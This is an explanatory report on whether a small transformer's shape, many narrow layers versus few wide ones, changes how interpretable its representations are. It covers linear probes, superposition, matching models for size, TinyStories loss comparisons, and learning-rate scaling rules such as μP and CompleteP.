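# Depth versus width in small transformers: does a model's shape change how interpretable its representations are?

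## Depth, width and three meanings of "interpretable"

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. With a fixed number of parameters, a designer can build many narrow layers or a few wide ones. The two models may predict text about equally well but compute their predictions differently.

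Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define interpretability research as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Few published experiments directly test whether the split between depth and width affects how easy this is, and total model size often varies too in those that come closest.

### One forward pass

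A forward pass is a single run of the model from input to output. Suppose the input is "The cat sat on the" and the model has to supply the next word. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total, which includes the original embedding, the residual stream.

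Each layer has two sublayers, the first of which is attention, made up of several heads that operate in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it (the attention pattern), mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's vector. Information moves between tokens only in this sublayer. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, then processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, projects the result back to d dimensions, and adds it to the token's vector. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the scores into probabilities,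 which should be high for "mat" or "floor" if the model is well trained.

The residual stream has no natural axes. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, gives exactly the same predictions, so it makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate of the residual stream is readable. MLP activations do have natural axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore reserve the word "neuron" for directions that the architecture singles out in this way.

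### Depth, width and shape

Depth (L) is the number of layers, and width (d) is the dimension of the residual stream. Shape is the combination of the two at a given parameter count. A standard layer has about 12d² weights, so the layers together have about 12 × L × d², excluding the embedding tables. Doubling the width therefore adds as many weights as quadrupling the depth. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the same scaling for image models, with parameter count linear in depth and quadratic in width.

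*Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) uses models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from 1 layer of width 125, through 4 layers of width 63, to 10 layers of width 40. In each case, L × d² is roughly 16,000.

Papers define "wide" differently. *Wide Attention Is the Way Forward for Transformers?* (Brown, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) kept the residual stream dimension constant and varied the number of heads per layer, comparing, for instance, 6 layers of 8 heads with a single layer of 48. The single-layer model also has one MLP instead of six. Across all the tasks, the widest models were on average 71% of the size of the deepest, so the comparison varies size as well as shape.

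### Three things "more interpretable" can mean

In one sense, a model is interpretable if someone can decode a property of interest, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, from one of its layers. The usual tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to a thermometer placed at many points in a network. The experimenter freezes the trained model, records the vectors that one layer produces for many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict the property from those vectors. High accuracy on new inputs means the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the property itself. Decodability describes a particular place in a model more than the model as a whole, since *Probing Transformer Representations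 Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that results vary with both the layer and the module within it.

A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, because the experimenter trains the probe separately from the model and the probe's score is not directly connected to the model's predictions. Causal intervention addresses this limitation by editing the activations partway through a forward pass and observing the effect on the output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a version in which researchers remove the information about a linguistic feature, such as part of speech. If the predictions get worse in the expected way, that is evidence that the model was relying on that information.

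Interpretability can also mean layer specialisation, the degree to which layers do different work and cannot replace one another. A specialised model is easier to describe because one can say roughly what each layer does. Depth does not guarantee specialisation. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, 2021) reported that image networks that are large relative to their training data develop long runs of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations, and that some of those layers can be removed without hurting performance.

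In the most demanding sense, a model is interpretable if a person can say what a given neuron or head does and can follow the computation from input to output. A major obstacle is superposition. A network represents features, which are properties of the input such as "this word is a verb", and in superposition it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works when most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. When they do, they interfere somewhat with each other. In an MLP, superposition produces neurons that respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them.

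An invented example shows that a model can be interpretable in one sense but not another. Two transformers of equal size receive a string of twenty tokens, each either "press", which toggles a lamp, or "wait", which does nothing. They must output whether the lamp, which starts off, is on at the end, and both always answer correctly. The first model has four narrow layers. A linear probe on its second layer recovers the state of the lamp 99% of the time, yet its neurons respond to mixtures of patterns that nobody can describe, and deleting the third layer changes no prediction. The second model has a single wide layer. One head attends equally to every token, so its output gives the proportion of presses. Each MLP neuron starts to respond once the count of presses passes a particular number. The neurons' contributions alternate between positive and negative, and they add up to "on" for odd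 counts and "off" for even ones. A person can follow the whole computation, but a linear probe placed between the attention and the MLP does little better than guessing, because the stream holds a count at that point and no single threshold separates odd counts from even ones.

So the four-layer model does well on decodability and badly on everything else. The single-layer model has perfectly readable components, but its hidden variable is hard to decode until the very end, and with only one layer it can't have differences between layers.

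### What different researchers expect

The argument for depth is that a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a problem made of dependent steps needs either several layers or much more width. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) tested this on a multi-hop task, in which the model has to follow a chain of references back through the sequence. Doubling both the number of heads and the width helped about as much as adding one layer, but required many more parameters. If each layer completes a step, a probe should be able to find the result of that step in the residual stream.

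This picture fits a common description of language models, given in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), in which early layers process token identity, position and syntax, middle layers combine context into meaning, and late layers prepare the output. In five models with 16 to 32 layers, the best layer for telling correct answers from wrong ones was at a relative depth (a layer's position as a share of the total) of 56% to 70%. These models have one to eight billion parameters and differ in many ways besides shape, so the pattern is consistent with the argument for depth but does not establish it.

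Alain and Bengio found something similar in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where a probe's error in predicting the object's category fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. They also pointed out that a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, so the error falls because the format of the information improves. In a transformer, this limit applies to the vectors of all the tokens taken together, but a single token's vector can gain information because attention brings it in from other tokens.

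The argument for width makes two separate claims. The first is that a layer with more dimensions can represent the same features with less overlap, which should make single neurons easier to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the main theoretical problem as how wide a layer must be for its features to be read back, and by what kind of decoder. The second claim, that training would use the extra dimensions to reduce overlap, is less clear. A wider layer might instead store more features with the same degree of overlap.

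The other part is about the number of steps. Brown and colleagues put it most plainly when they say that a one-layer model has only one layer to inspect. Their wide models matched the deep ones in accuracy (61.3% against 61.0%, averaged over four tasks and ten kinds of attention), but their only evidence on interpretability is attention maps for two short film reviews. In one, the weights fall on "terrible" and the model predicts a negative review, which makes sense. In the other, the largest weight falls on "The", which they take to mean that the model missed the importance of "loved". They may be right, but an attention map alone cannot confirm it.

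In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) suggest that attention heads in a one-layer model of width 1,024 may have clearer roles than those in a deeper network because they feed the output directly. Some of the model's 16 heads attended to tokens at a fixed distance, and others to the characters or the main object of the story. But the paper's readable neurons came from a model with eight layers and a width of only 64, which the argument about room would hardly predict. The paper compared them with neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model more than a thousand times larger, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of shape. Eldan and Li call their evidence preliminary.

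A transformer with few layers can still be hard to interpret. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets and showed that optimal solutions can have very different attention patterns. Even in a model that small, looking at one head or one MLP in isolation can be badly misleading.

The arguments for depth and for width conflict when a wide model can skip a step. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on number sequences in which each value follows from the previous two by a fixed rule. Under the rule "add the last two", a model that sees the sixth and seventh values but not the eighth could calculate the eighth and then the ninth. It could also calculate the ninth directly, as twice the seventh plus the sixth. Chen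 and colleagues found signs of such direct formulas in the attention patterns and suggest that extra width lets a model hold several of them in parallel, as an alternative to extra depth. A probe for the missing eighth value might find nothing in a model that uses a direct formula, because the model can predict the ninth without computing the eighth.

A third group of researchers would expect none of this to matter much once size and training are equal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) summarises a 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues as finding that performance depends mainly on the total number of parameters and only weakly on shape. The 100,000-parameter models described above reached similar loss (the error that training minimises) and accuracy at every depth from 1 to 10. In *The Depth Delusion* (2026), models of about 1.1 billion parameters had nearly the same loss at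 12, 24 and 48 layers, and did noticeably worse only at 64 and 80.

Some evidence contradicts this view. *MobileLLM* (2024) trained 19 models with about 125 or 350 million parameters and found that the deeper, thinner ones consistently did better. The *Index SLM Technical Report* itself found that a 36-layer model did better than a wider 9-layer one with the same 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters.

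These results all concern performance, and two models with the same loss can have very different internals, as in the lamp example. The closest evidence that deep and wide models have similar internals comes from Nguyen's image networks, where wide and deep networks without the long runs of duplicate layers had similar representations at the same relative depth. That finding may not carry over to transformers.

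### Why researchers use small models

Researchers study this question in small models partly because of cost. A fair comparison needs several shapes, each trained several times from different random starting weights, and most groups can't afford that at the scale of commercial models. Eldan and Li built their dataset of simple synthetic stories, limited to words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands, partly to get around this problem. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluent stories from it, and training usually takes less than a day on a single graphics processor.

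People have also come closest to completely understanding small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) notes that researchers had worked out mechanisms learned by one- and two-layer transformers, but that those learned by deeper ones remained an open problem.

Synthetic tasks have a known answer, whereas nobody can list the hidden variables behind a newspaper article. In the number sequences of Chen and colleagues, the experimenter chooses the rule, so every sequence has an exact label for a probe to predict. When the model had to infer which of two rules was in force, probes for the rule stayed near chance in one-layer models and in the first layer of two-layer models, but did very well in the second layer. The one-layer models still learned to predict the sequences, but more slowly. The two-layer models were larger because they had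 an extra layer, so the comparison did not hold total size equal. However, bad labels cannot explain the poor probe scores, because the true rule was known.

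## Matching two models for size

A comparison between a deep transformer and a wide one is useful only if both have the same number of parameters. Bigger models usually reach lower loss, and their layers may be easier to decode for that reason alone. However, parameters can reasonably be counted in more than one way, and two models with the same count still differ in several other ways.

### Counting the weights

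The attention sublayer has four weight matrices. Three of them turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. A head compares one token's query with other tokens' keys to set how much of each token's value goes into its output. The fourth matrix writes the result back to the residual stream. Each matrix has d rows and d columns, so attention has 4d² weights. The number of heads doesn't change this total, because the heads split the d dimensions evenly. With eight heads at width 512, each head gets 64 dimensions.

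The MLP has two matrices, one that expands the vector to 4d numbers and one that projects it back to d. Each has 4d² weights, so the MLP has 8d². Adding the attention block's 4d² gives 12d² weights per layer, or 12 × L × d² for L layers. This count excludes biases and normalisation weights, which add about 13d per layer in a standard design, or less than 1% at a width of 128.

Many recent models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices instead of two. Designers usually shrink its hidden layer to about 8d/3 so that the three matrices together still hold 8d² weights. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten transformer designs across many shapes, sizes its MLPs this way.

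The formula squares the width, so halving the width allows four times as many layers with the same total number of weights. For example, 2 layers of width 512, 8 layers of width 256 and 32 layers of width 128 all total 6,291,456 weights. The table also counts the embedding weights, which are one vector of length d for each of the 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

| Layers | Width | Weights in layers | Embedding table | Total | MLP neurons | Heads of size 64 |
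|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 6.29 million | 5.12 million | 11.41 million | 4,096 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.29 million | 2.56 million | 8.85 million | 8,192 | 32 |
| 32 | 128 | 6.29 million | 1.28 million | 7.57 million | 16,384 | 64 |

The totals are no longer equal. The widest model has 51% more parameters than the narrowest if the embedding and unembedding share one table, and 87% more if they use separate tables.

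An experimenter could match total parameters instead. To reach 11.41 million, the model of width 256 would need about 11 layers and the model of width 128 about 52. The narrowest counterpart of the same two-layer model therefore has 32 layers if the experimenter matches non-embedding parameters and about 52 if they match totals. For a question about layers, the non-embedding count makes more sense, since the embedding table only looks up a starting vector for each token. But the wide model's extra embedding parameters do give it more room to distinguish one token from another at the input and the output.

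The problem is worst in small models with large vocabularies. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, nearly avoid it by training on raw bytes, which gives them a vocabulary of only 256 symbols. At that size, the largest embedding table in the ladder above would have 131,000 weights, about 2% of the number in the layers. Wang and colleagues, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, first trained a series of models with a fixed total of about 400 million weights, then a second series with about 300 million weights in the layers of every model. In the first series, the weights inside the layers rose from 284 million in a 16-layer model to 345 million in a 70-layer one.

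### What else changes with shape

The last two columns of the table matter for interpretability. With the same number of weights, the 32-layer model has four times as many neurons as the two-layer model, and each neuron has a quarter as many weights. Counting readable neurons will give a different answer from calculating the share of neurons that are readable.

Researchers must also choose whether to fix the size of each attention head or the number of heads per layer. If every head has 64 dimensions, the deep model has four times as many heads in total. Wang and colleagues instead gave every layer 16 heads, so head size fell from 76 dimensions in their widest model to 40 in their narrowest. Sun and colleagues fixed head size at four dimensions, so among their models with 50 million parameters, the one-layer model had 500 heads and the 64-layer model had 63 per layer. An attention pattern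 from a head with four dimensions may not be much like one from a head with 76.

Matching models for size can also change the ratio between the widths of the MLP's hidden layer and the residual stream. Widths and layer counts are whole numbers, so few shapes match exactly. Sun and colleagues adjusted the MLPs to compensate, which brought every model within about 0.5% of its target size but made the ratio vary between about 3.4 and 4.6.

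Two models of equal size can also need different amounts of compute. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 12.6 million in the layers of every model on the ladder. Attention also compares tokens with one another, and the number of operations this takes grows with the length of the text and with L × d. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variable-Width Transformers* that the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, while the operations needed for these comparisons grow only in proportion to the width. Quadrupling the depth and halving the width therefore doubles the operations needed for comparisons.

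For a text of 512 tokens, the comparisons add about 2 million operations per token in the two-layer model and 8 million in the 32-layer one. The unembedding needs more operations in the wider model, about 10 million at width 512 and 2.6 million at width 128. The totals are therefore close, at roughly 25 million for the wide model and 24 million for the deep one. At 4,096 tokens, however, the deep model needs about twice as many operations as the wide one. Processing 4,096 tokens took about 3.0 trillion operations in the widest of Wang and colleagues' models and 4.4 trillion in the narrowest.

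The memory a transformer uses to store the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text also grows with L × d. It more than doubled across Wang and colleagues' shapes. The *Index SLM Technical Report* notes that the memory needed for activations during training grows in the same way.

Two models of the same size can differ in running time, because layers have to run one after another, while a graphics processor can do much of the work within a layer in parallel. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) found that width had no effect on the response time of smaller models. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of transformers for particle physics, found that a model shallower than the best shape has a higher loss but can need fewer hours of processor time.

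Depth and width together do not fully describe a model's shape, because layers can differ in width. Wu and colleagues kept the depth and parameter count fixed but made the middle layers narrower than the early and late ones. This lowered the loss by 0.02 to 0.04 at every size they tried, from 200 million to 2 billion parameters. Many of the depth effects described below are no larger than that.

### A worked example from TinyStories

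Eldan and Li trained models on their simple children's stories, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and up to 12 layers, and published each model's loss after a fixed number of training steps. Several pairs of these models have equal non-embedding size, because doubling the width d and dividing the depth L by four leaves L × d² unchanged. Eldan and Li do not pair the models this way, so the comparison that follows is this report's reading of their numbers.

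| Weights in layers | Eight layers: width and loss | Two layers: width and loss | Lower loss | Extra total parameters in the two-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 million | 64: 2.08 | 128: 1.92 | Wide, by 0.16 | 62% |
| 1.57 million | 128: 1.65 | 256: 1.60 | Wide, by 0.05 | 45% |
| 6.29 million | 256: 1.38 | 512: 1.39 | Deep, by 0.01 | 29% |
| 25.2 million | 512: 1.20 | 1,024: 1.27 | Deep, by 0.07 | 17% |

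As size grows, the deep model overtakes the wide one. A plausible explanation is that 64 dimensions are too few to represent what the stories require, however many layers the model has, while 512 are enough, so a third or fourth layer helps more than extra width. A fifth pair shows how much worse a single layer performs. With 12.6 million weights in the layers of each model, four layers of width 512 reached a loss of 1.27, while one layer of width 1,024 reached only 1.49.

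Part of the reversal could also come from the embedding tables. As the last column of the table shows, the wide model's extra embedding parameters shrink from 62% of the deep model's total to 17% over the same range in which the wide model's advantage disappears. Comparing models with similar total parameter counts gives some support to this explanation. A 12-layer model of width 128 (3.6 million parameters) reached 1.62, almost level with the 1.60 of a two-layer model of width 256 (4.1 million). At around 12 million parameters, 12 layers of width 256 beat two layers of width 512 by 1.34 to 1.39. The deep models do better when matched on total parameters, although their advantage still grows with size.

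The grid has other weaknesses as a test of shape. It gives one loss per model, to two decimal places, so a gap of 0.01 might not appear in a second run. Every pair in the table compares two layers with eight, so the table can't show which depth is best. The learning rate may also have suited some shapes better than others. The largest models had also stopped improving with size. With eight layers, the loss rose from 1.18 to 1.20 when the width increased from 768 to 1,024. The gap of 0.07 in the largest pair is bigger than this 0.02 rise, but not by enough to be conclusive.

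Eldan and Li also report that knowledge of facts seems to depend more on width, and keeping track of context more on depth. They gave the models nine short prompts about common knowledge ("Can cows fly?") and six that require information from earlier in the text. In one of the six, Anne has candy in her left pocket and chocolate in her right, and her mother asks what is in the left one. The one-layer model of width 1,024 got some facts right but failed every context prompt. An eight-layer model of width 64 got no facts right but stayed consistent with the context several times.

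Those two models differ in size by a factor of about 20, so the contrast does not isolate shape. The largest pair in the table is a fairer test, and Eldan and Li print both models' answers. By a common-sense reading, the wide two-layer model answers about seven of the nine factual prompts acceptably, and the deep eight-layer model about five. The deep model does better on the context prompts, with five acceptable answers out of six, compared with two or three for the wide model. In one of these prompts, Alice takes the apple out of a bag that held an apple and a carrot. The deep model gives the carrot as the next item, while the wide model repeats "the carrot and the carrot and the carrot".

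This fits the claim, but 15 prompts with one answer each are very little evidence, and the wide model's larger embedding table may itself help with facts. GPT-4's grades for the models' stories also fit the claim. In the largest pair, the deep model scored 0.43 points higher out of ten for consistency with the story's beginning but only 0.12 higher for grammar.

If the claim is right, two models with the same average loss could be good at different things. The shape that looks more interpretable might then depend on whether the probe tests for facts or for context.

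### Does shape affect performance?

Sun and colleagues' models show that the TinyStories pattern is not just a product of the embedding tables. They trained 152 shapes at 12 sizes between 0.3 and 50 million parameters, using the byte vocabulary, which keeps the tables small. At 0.3 million parameters, the best model had six layers and a loss of 1.947. Using one layer raised the loss by only 0.02, while using 24 raised it by 0.18. At 20 million, the best model had 24 layers, and being too shallow was now worse than being too deep. Using one layer raised the loss by 0.23, while using 64 raised it by less than 0.01. At 50 million, the best model had 40 layers.

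The change may also come earlier than the TinyStories grid suggests. At 0.6 million parameters, Sun and colleagues' eight-layer model already had a lower loss than their two-layer model (1.587 against 1.634). The two studies used different text and vocabularies, so their losses are not directly comparable, but we would expect an earlier change if embedding tables had made the wide models in TinyStories look better than they were. Sun and colleagues used one base learning rate, did not match compute, and trained many of their shapes only once.

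Their results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. At 20 million parameters, every depth they tried from 10 to 64 layers came within 0.008 of the best loss. Someone who sampled only that range would conclude that shape hardly matters, as Kaplan and colleagues did in 2020. Wang and colleagues note that this conclusion held within the range early studies considered.

Later work found exceptions. In 2020, Levine and colleagues argued from theory that self-attention has two regimes, and that extra depth uses parameters efficiently in only one of them. The boundary between the regimes depends on the network's width. This agrees with the results from the small models, where depth became worthwhile only once the network was wide enough. Petty and colleagues (2024) compared models of equal size but different shapes on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar words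 and structures in new combinations. Wang and colleagues read these results as a sign that deeper models may generalise better, while Sun and colleagues emphasise that the returns to depth diminished. Two models can therefore have similar loss on ordinary text but differ in how well they handle unfamiliar combinations.

Experiments with larger models mostly fit a curve that is high at both ends and nearly flat in the middle. The advantage of 36 layers over 9 in the *Index SLM Technical Report* fits this curve if 9 layers is too few and 36 is still near the flat part. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), standard transformers did best with 24 layers. With 64, their loss was 0.076 higher at 374 million parameters and 0.035 higher at 778 million. In Wang and colleagues' 400-million-parameter series, the standard design's loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32, even though the deeper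 model had more weights inside its layers.

The best depth for a given model size also depends on how the layers connect. Wang and colleagues tested two newer designs that change the residual stream. One gives the model several parallel streams, and the other lets each layer use a selective mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. In both designs, loss fell as the model became deeper and narrower. Between 16 and 32 layers, it fell from 2.729 to 2.699 in the first design and from 2.751 to 2.718 in the second. It kept falling up to 70 layers, whether they matched total size or only the weights in the layers. A finding that deep models are worse may therefore apply only to one kind of residual connection.

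*The Depth Delusion* makes the most forceful case for width, arguing that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth and that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep. Its 1.1-billion-parameter models follow the same curve as those in the other studies, with the lowest loss at 24 layers (2.821) and the highest at 80 (2.978). But 48 layers did slightly better than 12 (2.839 against 2.847), which does not support a general preference for width.

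The paper's broader claims are much weaker. Its formula limits useful depth to 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, or about 19 layers for a width of 2,432. Yet its best 3-billion-parameter model has that width and 40 layers, and beat wider models with 16 and 24 layers. The paper gives two different sizes, 6.38 and 7.08 billion parameters, for the 64-layer model in its main comparison. If the smaller figure is correct, the 64-layer model lost to one with more parameters. Every result comes from a single random seed and a single peak learning rate, and the error bars show variation within one run, not between runs.

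The derivation of the growth rates also contains a mistake. The loss formula at that point depends on depth D and width W only through D × W², so minimising it can determine how large the model should be, but not how to divide that size between depth and width.

Researchers also disagree about how the best shape changes as models grow. In Sun and colleagues' fit, the best depth grows faster than the best width. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the ratio of width to depth should settle at a constant. Its reasoning is that if loss contains a term a/d that shrinks with width and a term b/L that shrinks with depth, then minimising their sum at a fixed L × d² gives d/L = a/(2b) at any size. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, where the learning rate and batch size were tuned for each shape, the best ratio grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count. By the usual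 formula, that means almost all the growth should go into width. The three studies differ in data, tuning and range of sizes, so a shape that is balanced in one setting may be too deep or too wide in another.

A small difference in size can easily be mistaken for an effect of shape. *Width Vs Depth* (Courneya and Ly, 2026) compares two models with about 3.9 million parameters each, one with 21 layers of width 128 and the other with 9 layers of width 192, both trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The deep model had a slightly lower loss, 3.137 against 3.149, and Courneya and Ly conclude that depth can beat width even at tiny scales. However, the deep model also has 1.9% more parameters in total and about 7% more inside its layers. *The Depth Delusion* quotes a scaling rule fitted by Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss is proportional to the parameter count to the power of −0.076. By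 that rule, 7% more weights would lower the loss by about 0.016, more than the whole gap. Courneya and Ly also trained each model only once, and several of their benchmark scores are close to random guessing. The wide model did slightly better on a test of grammar.

On algorithmic tasks, the results depend on the algorithm. Depth made little difference to the 100,000-parameter graph models described earlier. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why width can replace depth on such problems. One task is to tell whether a graph with n nodes forms one large cycle or two cycles half as long. If the width grows more slowly than n, a widely used conjecture implies that the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of n. If the width grows in proportion to n, two layers are enough, because attention can collect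 every edge of the graph in a single token and the MLP can compute the answer from it.

The proof assumes that an MLP can compute any function of a token's vector, so it counts width and depth but does not hold the number of parameters fixed. It still shows that wide and deep models can solve the same problem by quite different methods. In the experiments, which did limit the parameter count, wide models were as accurate as deep ones on some tasks and ran much faster.

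### Equal size, equal compute or equal loss

Equal size, equal compute and equal loss are three different controls, and an experimenter can rarely have all of them at once.

Comparing models that arrange the same number of weights differently is the most direct test of shape, but the models can still differ in quality. In the largest TinyStories pair, the eight-layer model has a loss 0.07 lower than the two-layer model. If a probe recovered some property more accurately from the eight-layer model, the reason might be its depth or just that it is the better model.

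Researchers can match compute to find out which shape performs better for the same amount of arithmetic. On long texts the deep model needs more compute per token, so it would have to be smaller or train on fewer tokens. A laboratory that pays by the hour may prefer to match processor time, which favours shallow models more strongly. Neither comparison is very informative about interpretability, because the two models may differ in size, training data and loss.

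Comparing models with the same loss can show whether models that predict equally well do so in different ways. In the TinyStories grid, a model with four layers of width 512 and one with two layers of width 1,024 both reached a loss of 1.27, although the second has twice as many weights in its layers. GPT-4 graded their stories almost equally for consistency (8.50 and 8.52), but the four-layer model scored higher at following instructions (8.34 versus 8.04). If probes or neurons differed between two such models, a difference in loss could not be the cause.

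To match two models on loss, the experimenter must either make one model larger, which changes the number of neurons and dimensions, or stop the better model's training early, which may leave its representations half-formed. A stronger design trains each shape at several sizes and measures loss and interpretability for every model. The experimenter can then compare shapes at equal non-embedding size and again at equal loss. A difference that appears in both comparisons is much more likely to come from shape.

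## Training both shapes fairly

Two transformers with the same number of weights can still need different hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves per step, and the spread of the random values that the weights start from. If someone tunes these settings on a wide, shallow model and reuses them on a narrow, deep one, the deep model may perform worse and have less developed representations simply because the settings do not suit it.

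### Width and the learning rate

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured this problem in a network with two hidden layers that classified small images. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest one performed very badly or failed to train.

The shift comes from how each neuron's sum of n weighted values grows with n. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. A training step moves all the weights in directions that reduce the same error, so the changes add up and their combined effect grows in proportion to n.

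The simplest example is a network with one input x, n hidden values and one output. It multiplies x by a list of weights U, multiplies the results by a second list V, and adds up the products. Under standard settings, U starts with a variance of 1 and V with a variance of 1/n, so the initial output is no larger than about x. One step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple θ of U to V, and the same multiple of V to U, where θ depends on the error. The new output includes θ times the sum of the squares of U, which is about θn. The output of a network of width 512 therefore changes about four times as much in one step as the output of a network of width 128.

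Lowering the learning rate everywhere would stop this, but token embeddings do not learn faster as width increases, so in a wide model they would hardly learn. *Tensor Programs V* gives this as the reason a very wide transformer underperformed even with the best single learning rate. A probe of such a model's early layers might find little, and the experimenter could wrongly blame width.

Maximal update parametrisation (μP) scales each group of weights separately, so that every layer's features change by a similar amount per step at any width. In the example above, it initialises V with variance 1/n², divides V's learning rate by n and multiplies U's by n. Changes to the output then stay around θ at any width.

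Doubling the width of a transformer trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, means halving the starting variance and learning rate of the weights in the layers. It also means halving a multiplier on the output scores, while the embedding settings stay the same. Attention scores need to be divided by head size instead of its square root, which matters if head size changes with shape.

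### Depth and the residual stream

Depth causes a similar problem, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast the sum of these additions grows in a simplified residual network with L layers. Before training, the additions are nearly independent, so their sum grows with √L. During training, the changes to the additions tend to point the same way, so the sum of the changes grows with L.

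The remedy is to multiply the output of each attention or MLP sublayer (a residual branch) by L^(−α), where L is the depth. If the learning rate scales as L^(α−1), each layer changes the stream by an amount proportional to L^(−α) × L^(α−1), or 1/L, so the total change across L layers doesn't depend on depth. This works for any α from 0.5 to 1. Setting α = 0.5 makes both the factor and the learning rate fall as 1/√L, while α = 1 makes the factor fall as 1/L and keeps the learning rate constant.

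Researchers disagreed about the best rule. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) connects the 1/√L factor to earlier work on stable residual networks. It also cites a 2023 result in which the learning rate has to fall as L^(−3/2), a 64-fold reduction between 2 and 32 layers. In another 2023 paper, Greg Yang and others argued that α = 0.5 was best in practice and that no value of α would let one set of hyperparameters work at every depth.

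Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested transformers with 2 to 128 layers. With α = 1, the best learning rate and starting spread stayed almost constant as depth changed, whereas standard settings, width-only μP and α = 0.5 all needed retuning. They call the α = 1 version CompleteP.

Under CompleteP, an experimenter can tune a small model once and calculate the settings for each shape from it. The table covers the previous section's three models, which each have 6.29 million weights in their layers. Each entry is the number to multiply the small model's setting by, where the small model has 2 layers of width 128.

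| Setting | 2 layers, width 512 | 8 layers, width 256 | 32 layers, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance of weights in the layers | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Learning rate of those weights (Adam) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Weight decay, which pulls those weights towards zero | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Multiplier on the output scores | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Multiplier on each residual branch | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

If the rules hold at this size, a single learning rate for all three models would therefore be wrong by a factor of up to four for at least one of them. The rules may not hold exactly, because *Tensor Programs V* found that hyperparameters transferred well between language models with a width of at least about 256 and a depth of at least about 4, and the starting model here is below both.

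Zheng and colleagues tested the same kind of scaling with newer optimisers, at widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 256. The best learning rate shifted only slightly. With the Sophia optimiser, standard settings reached a lower loss after tuning. In another series, standard settings seemed to work across moderate depths, but training became unstable once the researchers removed the normalisation layers, which had partly hidden the problem.

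The safest approach is to use the rules to choose a starting point, then try several learning rates around it for each shape, with the same amount of tuning for both. Even then, further tuning may improve the models. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), a 50-million-parameter model with one set of hyperparameters for the whole network needed 2.3 times as much training to match one with separate settings for each type of module.

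### Lazy layers

Both α = 0.5 and α = 1 keep the stream stable, so Dey and colleagues use a residual branch with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, to explain why one would work better. The branch adds L^(−α) × w₂ × w₁ × h to the stream h. A training step changes each weight by an amount proportional to L^(α−1). In the resulting change to the output, the part due to each weight's change alone is proportional to 1/L, and the part due to the product of the two changes is proportional to L^(α−2).

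Relative to the other terms, the product term scales as L^(α−1). This factor is constant when α = 1 but falls as 1/√L when α = 0.5, so the product term's relative size in a 64-layer model is an eighth of what it would be with one layer. The branch then responds to training almost as if it were a linear function of its weights, and Dey and colleagues call such a layer lazy.

The word "lazy" often describes a more extreme case, in which a network's features barely move from their random starting values. Layers that are lazy in Dey and colleagues' sense can still change their features, but each weight moves by a smaller fraction of its original size as the network gets deeper. Dey and colleagues checked the 1/√L decline only in a toy model and did not probe the representations of their transformers.

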